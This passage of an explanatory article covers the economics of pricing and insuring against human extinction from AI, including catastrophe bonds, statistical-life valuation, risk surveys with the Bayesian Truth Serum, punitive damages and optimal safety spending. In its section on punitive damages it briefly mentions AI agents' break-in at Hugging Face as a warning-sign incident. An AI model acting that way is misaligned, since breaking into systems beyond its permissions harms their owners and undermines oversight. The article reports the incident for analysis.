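Someone who read the last payment as a probability would think the disaster was as likely as not. A modeller could correct the figure by estimating M, but that requires deciding how bad the disaster would be, which is much of what the bond was supposed to reveal. Cyber bonds have a milder version of this problem. Investors wanted to be paid about 5.5 times the expected loss on the Beazley bond, and only a separate catastrophe model could distinguish the expected loss from the extra charge.

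Comparisons between bonds would be more informative. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger, and investors demanded 4% from one and 2% from the other, the first developer's disaster would be roughly twice as likely, provided that both disasters would leave investors equally poor, so that M largely cancelled out. A regulator could use this ratio to decide which developer to inspect first. But investors would need to know how the two companies differed, and Trout and colleagues doubt that they would, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Issuers would have to pay for an expert assessment before selling the bond, so the bond could not replace underwriting. Investors must also put up the full amount in cash beforehand, which makes the cover expensive. Bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

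The distortion reverses for a disaster that investors do not expect to survive. They need no payment for the risk of losing their money in it, because they would not be alive to use the money. If half the disasters that could trigger a bond would kill its holders and the other half would leave their wealth unchanged, a 1% chance of disaster would produce a yearly payment of only about 0.5%. If every such disaster would kill the holders, the payment would be zero, however likely the disaster was.

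## Human extinction as an insured loss

The price of a bond cannot be used to estimate the probability of a disaster that would kill all its holders, but economists can still put a monetary value on the deaths. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10m, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400tn. If AI had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, the expected cost to the United States would be $3.4tn a year, which is about 11% of the country's annual output, or $10,000 a person.

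The figure is finite, unlike the price in Weitzman's dismal theorem. A modeller could therefore add extinction to a catalogue as one more event, with a yearly rate of 0.1% and a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. With the 10% return on capital and 27% expense share of the hurricane examples, the output would be:

| Measure | Extinction of the US population |
|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $3.4tn |
| 100-year loss | zero |
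| Tail value at risk, worst 1% | $340tn |
| Premium, with the 100-year loss as capital | $4.7tn |
| Premium, with the tail value at risk as capital | $51tn |

For human extinction, two capital rules that are both defensible for hurricanes give premiums that differ by a factor of 11. The higher premium exceeds the annual GDP of the United States.

A third answer is zero, because insurers set prices from the claims they expect to pay, and after extinction nobody would file, judge or pay a claim. Customers would also have no reason to buy the cover, since people buy life insurance for the family they leave behind and extinction would leave no family. The $3.4tn is therefore a measure of harm, useful at most for estimating what prevention is worth.

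### What the value of a life measures

In an Australian Treasury lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh points out that the value of a statistical life is a way of valuing small reductions in risk. A value of $10m does not mean that anyone would accept $10m in exchange for certain death.

Scaling up from small risks goes wrong once the payment becomes large compared with a person's income. Jones puts average American consumption at $56,000 a year, so a $10m life is worth about 180 years of it. The last column below shows the most that people would give up from one year's consumption, using the utility formula from the climate debate with risk aversion of 2:

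| Chance of death | Price at $10m a life | Share of a year's consumption | Most that people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 18% | 15% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 180% | 64% |
| 10% | $1m | 1,800% | 95% |

At 0.1% the correction is modest. At 10% the standard method produces a bill that nobody could pay.

The same limit appears when the calculation covers the world. If each of 8 billion lives were valued at $10m, a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would cost $80tn a year, most of world output. If lives were valued in proportion to local incomes, the cost would fall to a little over a tenth of world output, but a poor person's death would count for much less than a rich person's.

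The people in the studies behind the $10m also had families, towns and countries that would outlive them. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. In an earlier paper on AI and growth, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people think the 10% chance of extinction is worse. If they are right, the $3.4 quadrillion is too low.

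The loss figure is too low for anyone who cares about people not yet born. Leigh describes two views that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction harms only the living. On the total view, extinction also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed.

The discount rate then largely determines the total. Leigh notes that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now. By the same formula, those 8 billion lives equal 55 million present lives at 1%. The right rate cannot be inferred from any market, because future people cannot buy insurance, vote or sue.

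### Why a return period fails

A 0.1% yearly chance corresponds to a return period of 1,000 years. For a hurricane, this means both that the storm has a one in 1,000 chance of happening next year and that, over a long run of years, it happens about once every 1,000 years. Insurers rely on the long-run frequency when they collect premiums in quiet years to refill their reserves.

The average annual loss from extinction can only be an average over possible versions of next year, not over a long run of successive years. At an annual probability of 0.1%, a simulation of 10,000 years would contain about ten extinctions, but real history could contain at most one. No good years would follow in which an insurer could make up the loss.

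Return periods are usually calculated from a constant annual risk, which is also doubtful for AI. Jones assumes that the danger from AI falls in a single period of perhaps ten years. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, but if all of it falls in the next decade, it is about 1% a year until then and almost nothing afterwards. An insurer who used the century's average would charge about a tenth of what the risk warrants in the first decade and too much after that.

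Past survival is a poor check on the yearly risk of extinction, because survivors can never find extinction in their own record. A forecaster in 2025 might have thought it equally likely that the yearly risk since 1945 had been 1% or 0.01%. Humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving those 80 years at the higher rate and a 99% chance at the lower one, so by ordinary statistics the forecaster should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 31%. But anyone able to look at the record must find 80 years of survival, whichever rate is true, and on that reasoning the probability should stay at 50%. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. The dispute hardly matters yet for advanced AI, since four years of survival would barely change the probability under either calculation.

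### The value of waiting

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares acting with not acting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that this comparison is biased when an action cannot be undone and better information will become available later. A decision-maker who waits can still act later, and the benefit of keeping that choice open is called option value.

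Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth $5tn and has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in the United States, an expected loss of $3.4tn. Releasing it looks worthwhile, with an expected net gain of $1.6tn. Now suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the system is dangerous, and that the delay would cost $0.5tn. Waiting is then worth almost $4.5tn, because the developer releases the system only if it is safe. The option value of waiting is the difference between the two, about $2.9tn. A test that caught only 15% of dangerous systems would still justify the delay.

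Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the system would have cured diseases, some patients it could have saved will die during the year of testing. A rival may release something worse in the meantime. Some dangers may also appear only in use, so a year of laboratory testing would reveal little about them. Lashkari makes the related point that Jones's models include only a single decision at the start, although people adopt AI and learn about its dangers at the same time.

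A premium includes none of this. If an insurer charged the expected loss of $3.4tn, the release would still go ahead, because its benefits exceed that amount.

### What the probability estimates are worth

The 0.1% used so far is close to a well-known estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Leigh cites. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with AI responsible for about ten percentage points, or roughly 0.1% a year. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse that leaves some people alive.

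Other estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the odds of extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

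The prices in the table come from spreading each chance evenly over a period and multiplying the yearly rate by $3.4 quadrillion. Where an estimate has no single date, the period is an assumption.

| Estimate | Chance | Period | Yearly chance | Expected yearly cost to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | to 2100 | 0.005% | $0.17tn |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | to 2100 | 0.04% | $1.3tn |
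| AI researchers, lower median | 5% | a century, assumed | 0.05% | $1.7tn |
| Ord | about 10% | a century | 0.11% | $3.6tn |
| Anthropic researcher | over 10% | ten years, assumed | over 1% | over $36tn |

The highest price is more than 200 times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts cover different periods, which forecasters often don't state, and part because they define the catastrophe differently. For example, a future in which people survive without control of their world would not trigger a payout of $10m per death.

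Lashkari lists several biases that may affect the researchers' answers. People tend to shift small probabilities towards the middle of the scale, overrate dangers that come easily to mind and respond to the way a question is framed. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, who complained that many of the survey's questions start from the perspective of people worried about extinction. This is a fair objection to the size of the researchers' estimates, but it does not show that the true probability is negligible. The superforecasters, who had no stake in AI research, also gave estimates above zero.

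Epidemic forecasters could at least compare some of their predictions with a laboratory trial. No trial could test these.

Lashkari suggests that a planner who dislikes ambiguity could instead judge each policy by the worst probability in the plausible range, which is 1% a year in the table above. This avoids averaging numbers that nobody trusts, but it lets whoever offers the most extreme plausible estimate determine the policy.

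### A fee in place of a premium

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, accepts that no private policy could cover such a disaster and proposes a compulsory government programme. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would take on the developer's liability for uninsurable disasters.

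Trout acknowledges that the government would be as judgment-proof as everyone else after an extinction, so the fee buys no cover for that case. It works as a tax on risk, meant to make developers more careful.

A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts and developers. Developers know most about their own models, but they also have the strongest reason to understate the danger, since a higher estimate raises their fees. To counter this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

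Organisers ask each respondent for an answer and for a guess at how everyone else will answer. They then pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether models of a certain size have more than a 1% chance of causing a named disaster within ten years. Respondents predict on average that 25% will say yes, and in fact 40% do. The score for each answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

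score for "yes" = ln(0.40 / 0.25) = +0.47

score for "no" = ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22

The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high expects more people to share that view than a sceptic does. They therefore expect the average prediction, which includes the sceptics' guesses, to underestimate how common their view is, so they expect their true opinion to score best. A separate payment for accurate guesses gives people a reason to predict others' answers carefully.

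The argument requires respondents to believe that most others are answering honestly and to have no interest in lying that outweighs the payment. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would either raise the payments or ignore each developer's own answers when setting its fee. The payments might not have to be enormous, because with 200 respondents, a developer that halved its estimate would lower the average by about 0.25%, saving $2.5m on a $1bn fee.

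Ignoring a developer's own estimates when setting its fee would give it a reason to exaggerate them, because they would raise only its rivals' fees. Trout counts this as a strength because it stops developers from agreeing to keep estimates low, but the exaggerated estimates would still be dishonest.

The method also needs people to predict others' answers from private knowledge. Trout would ban participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey, since everyone could base their predictions on a published result. Large public surveys of AI researchers already exist, and a government could hardly forbid new ones.

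A more basic weakness is that the payment rule rewards experts for honest answers, and honest experts can all make the same mistake. The virologists who overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory had no obvious reason to lie.

The size of the fee is another difficulty. If five developers shared the expected yearly cost equally, each would owe about $33bn on the superforecasters' estimate and $720bn on Ord's. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 implies about $67bn a year. The smaller fee would take about half of that, and the larger, at more than ten times the company's revenue, would force it to close.

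Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a reactor's power output, so owners could not lower them by running a plant more safely. A fee based on computing power has much the same fault, because a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large training runs unless the survey distinguished between them. Better safety methods would lower the estimates for everyone, including rivals who had not helped pay for those methods.

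Trout would deal with the free-riding by spending the fees on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers choose projects to support, and the government raises each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. One contribution of $100m attracts no public money. Four contributions of $25m produce

(5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400m

of which the government pays $300m. The formula rewards projects that many developers find useful. With only a handful of large developers, though, they could easily agree to support one another's projects for the sake of the subsidy, and Trout accepts that the scheme would need defences against collusion.

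### Punitive damages for warning signs

Gabriel Weil's alternative is to award larger punitive damages for smaller harms that signal the risk of an uninsurable one. The developer would then pay while it still exists and there are victims to sue it.

The incidents have to be frequent for developers to be able to pay the damages. At a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, the damages would have to average $3.4tn a year. With one suitable incident a year, that would be more than three times what a $1tn company could pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. With 100 such incidents a year, each would cost $34bn. On the superforecasters' estimate, a single yearly incident would cost about $170bn, which the largest developers might survive.

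Trout raises four objections. Nobody has used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Harms that reliably signal an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the connection between the harm and the risk case by case, with erratic results. And a developer might get more from hiring better lawyers than from making its models safer.

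The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard the third objection would be to overcome. A jury would have to decide how much more likely human extinction was, given the break-in. If one expert witness put the increase at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, the damages based on American lives would be $3.4bn or $340bn respectively.

But Weil's proposal has an advantage over Trout's fee. It charges the developer whose system misbehaved, so a company that prevents incidents saves money even if its rivals don't prevent theirs. Trout's survey would produce one agreed number a year, but the fee would treat developers of the same size alike.

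### How much to spend

Both schemes need a probability before they can charge anybody. Some economists instead ask how much a society should spend on safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even by standard cost-benefit analysis. They reject a common argument based on future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today and democratic governments could not act on it.

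Jones estimates how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The model includes one danger, a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Counting only Americans now alive, Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of its output on AI safety every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1%, and a third of the cases justified no spending. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount was probably at least 1% of output, or more than $310bn a year.

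Spending 15.8% of output a year appears to be far too much by Jones's own measure. Output is about $85,000 a person, so the spending comes to roughly $134,000 each over ten years. In the model, it cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10m a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 a person, and even removing the whole 1% would be worth only $100,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats a whole decade's income as one unit, so lives count ten times too heavily against spending. The table corrects for this and leaves everything else in the model alone:

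| Assumption | Yearly spending, Jones's formula | Yearly spending, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk over ten years | 15.8% of output | none |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | none |
| 5% risk | about 33% | about 8% |
| 10% risk | about 40% | about 16% |

The corrected model still supports very large spending for anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimates and expects the danger within a decade, or who gives some weight to people not yet born. It no longer supports such spending at a 1% risk if only people now alive count, unless safety work is much cheaper than Jones assumes. Jones says the figures already depend heavily on how well the spending works, which may be the more useful lesson. In 2020 Americans gave up about 4% of output, or $3,400 each, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Spending the same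 amount on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.034 percentage points.

### Risk aversion and growth

In an earlier paper, Jones considers whether to accept the danger, given how much AI might raise living standards. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk. Jones estimates that the ratio is six for Americans today. It rises as they get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

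The answer then depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With risk aversion of 1, people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. If the annual risk of extinction is 2%, they should not start under either assumption.

A second version has a single danger at the beginning. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that is worth accepting in return for 10% growth:

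| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they add years of life, which is also what people would lose in an extinction. When risk aversion is above 1, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of satisfaction, but extra years do not lose their value in that way.

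Discounting the future less can raise or lower the largest acceptable risk of extinction. Suppose AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, and risk aversion is 2. Discounting less then lowers the largest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more future people are at stake. If AI also doubled lifespans, discounting less raises it from 30% to 91%, because those future people would live longer too. The arithmetic is correct, so the fact that it justifies a 91% chance of extinction is a reason to distrust the welfare measure.

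With risk aversion of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would develop transformative AI only if the one-off chance of extinction were below 0.28%. Jones's formula gives a limit of about 15% for the same three values, so the roughly 50-fold difference must come from other assumptions, such as how much worse death is than living on today's income.

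### Several catastrophes at once

Each of these calculations considers AI by itself, which can mislead, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes*. They imagine two future disasters that would each halve consumption. With risk aversion of 2, people would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either one but only 60% to prevent both, since a person who has already given up 40% feels every further sacrifice more. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, each passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet the best policy is to prevent only one.

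Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real threats, which did not include AI. With risk aversion of 2, a government should prevent epidemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, and accept the risks of climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With risk aversion of 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism or storms. Climate catastrophe moves up because it is rare but severe, the kind of disaster very cautious people most want to avoid. They describe the numbers as speculative, but the reversal does not depend on any one of them being exact.

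Extinction does not fit the main model in Martin and Pindyck (2015), which assumes that disasters recur and that people rebuild from what is left. With risk aversion above 1, a disaster that took all consumption would make the loss infinite. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption and find that avoiding major pandemics is worth at least 10% of consumption a year. The 2015 paper treats a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people as a 17.5% fall in consumption. At that ratio, the death of everyone would count as a 500% fall, but consumption cannot fall by more than 100%.

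A disaster that leaves people poorer makes the next loss hurt more, so it raises the value of preventing other disasters. But a second extinction risk, such as nuclear war, lowers the value of preventing extinction from AI, because the people saved from AI could still die in the war.

Leigh wants governments to consider how each new technology changes the yearly chance of extinction, as well as what it does for growth. The $3.4 quadrillion figure is useful for that, though no insurer could use it. A safety programme that cost $100bn a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. To do that, it would have to cut the extinction risk from AI by about 3% on Ord's estimate, or by 60% on the superforecasters'.
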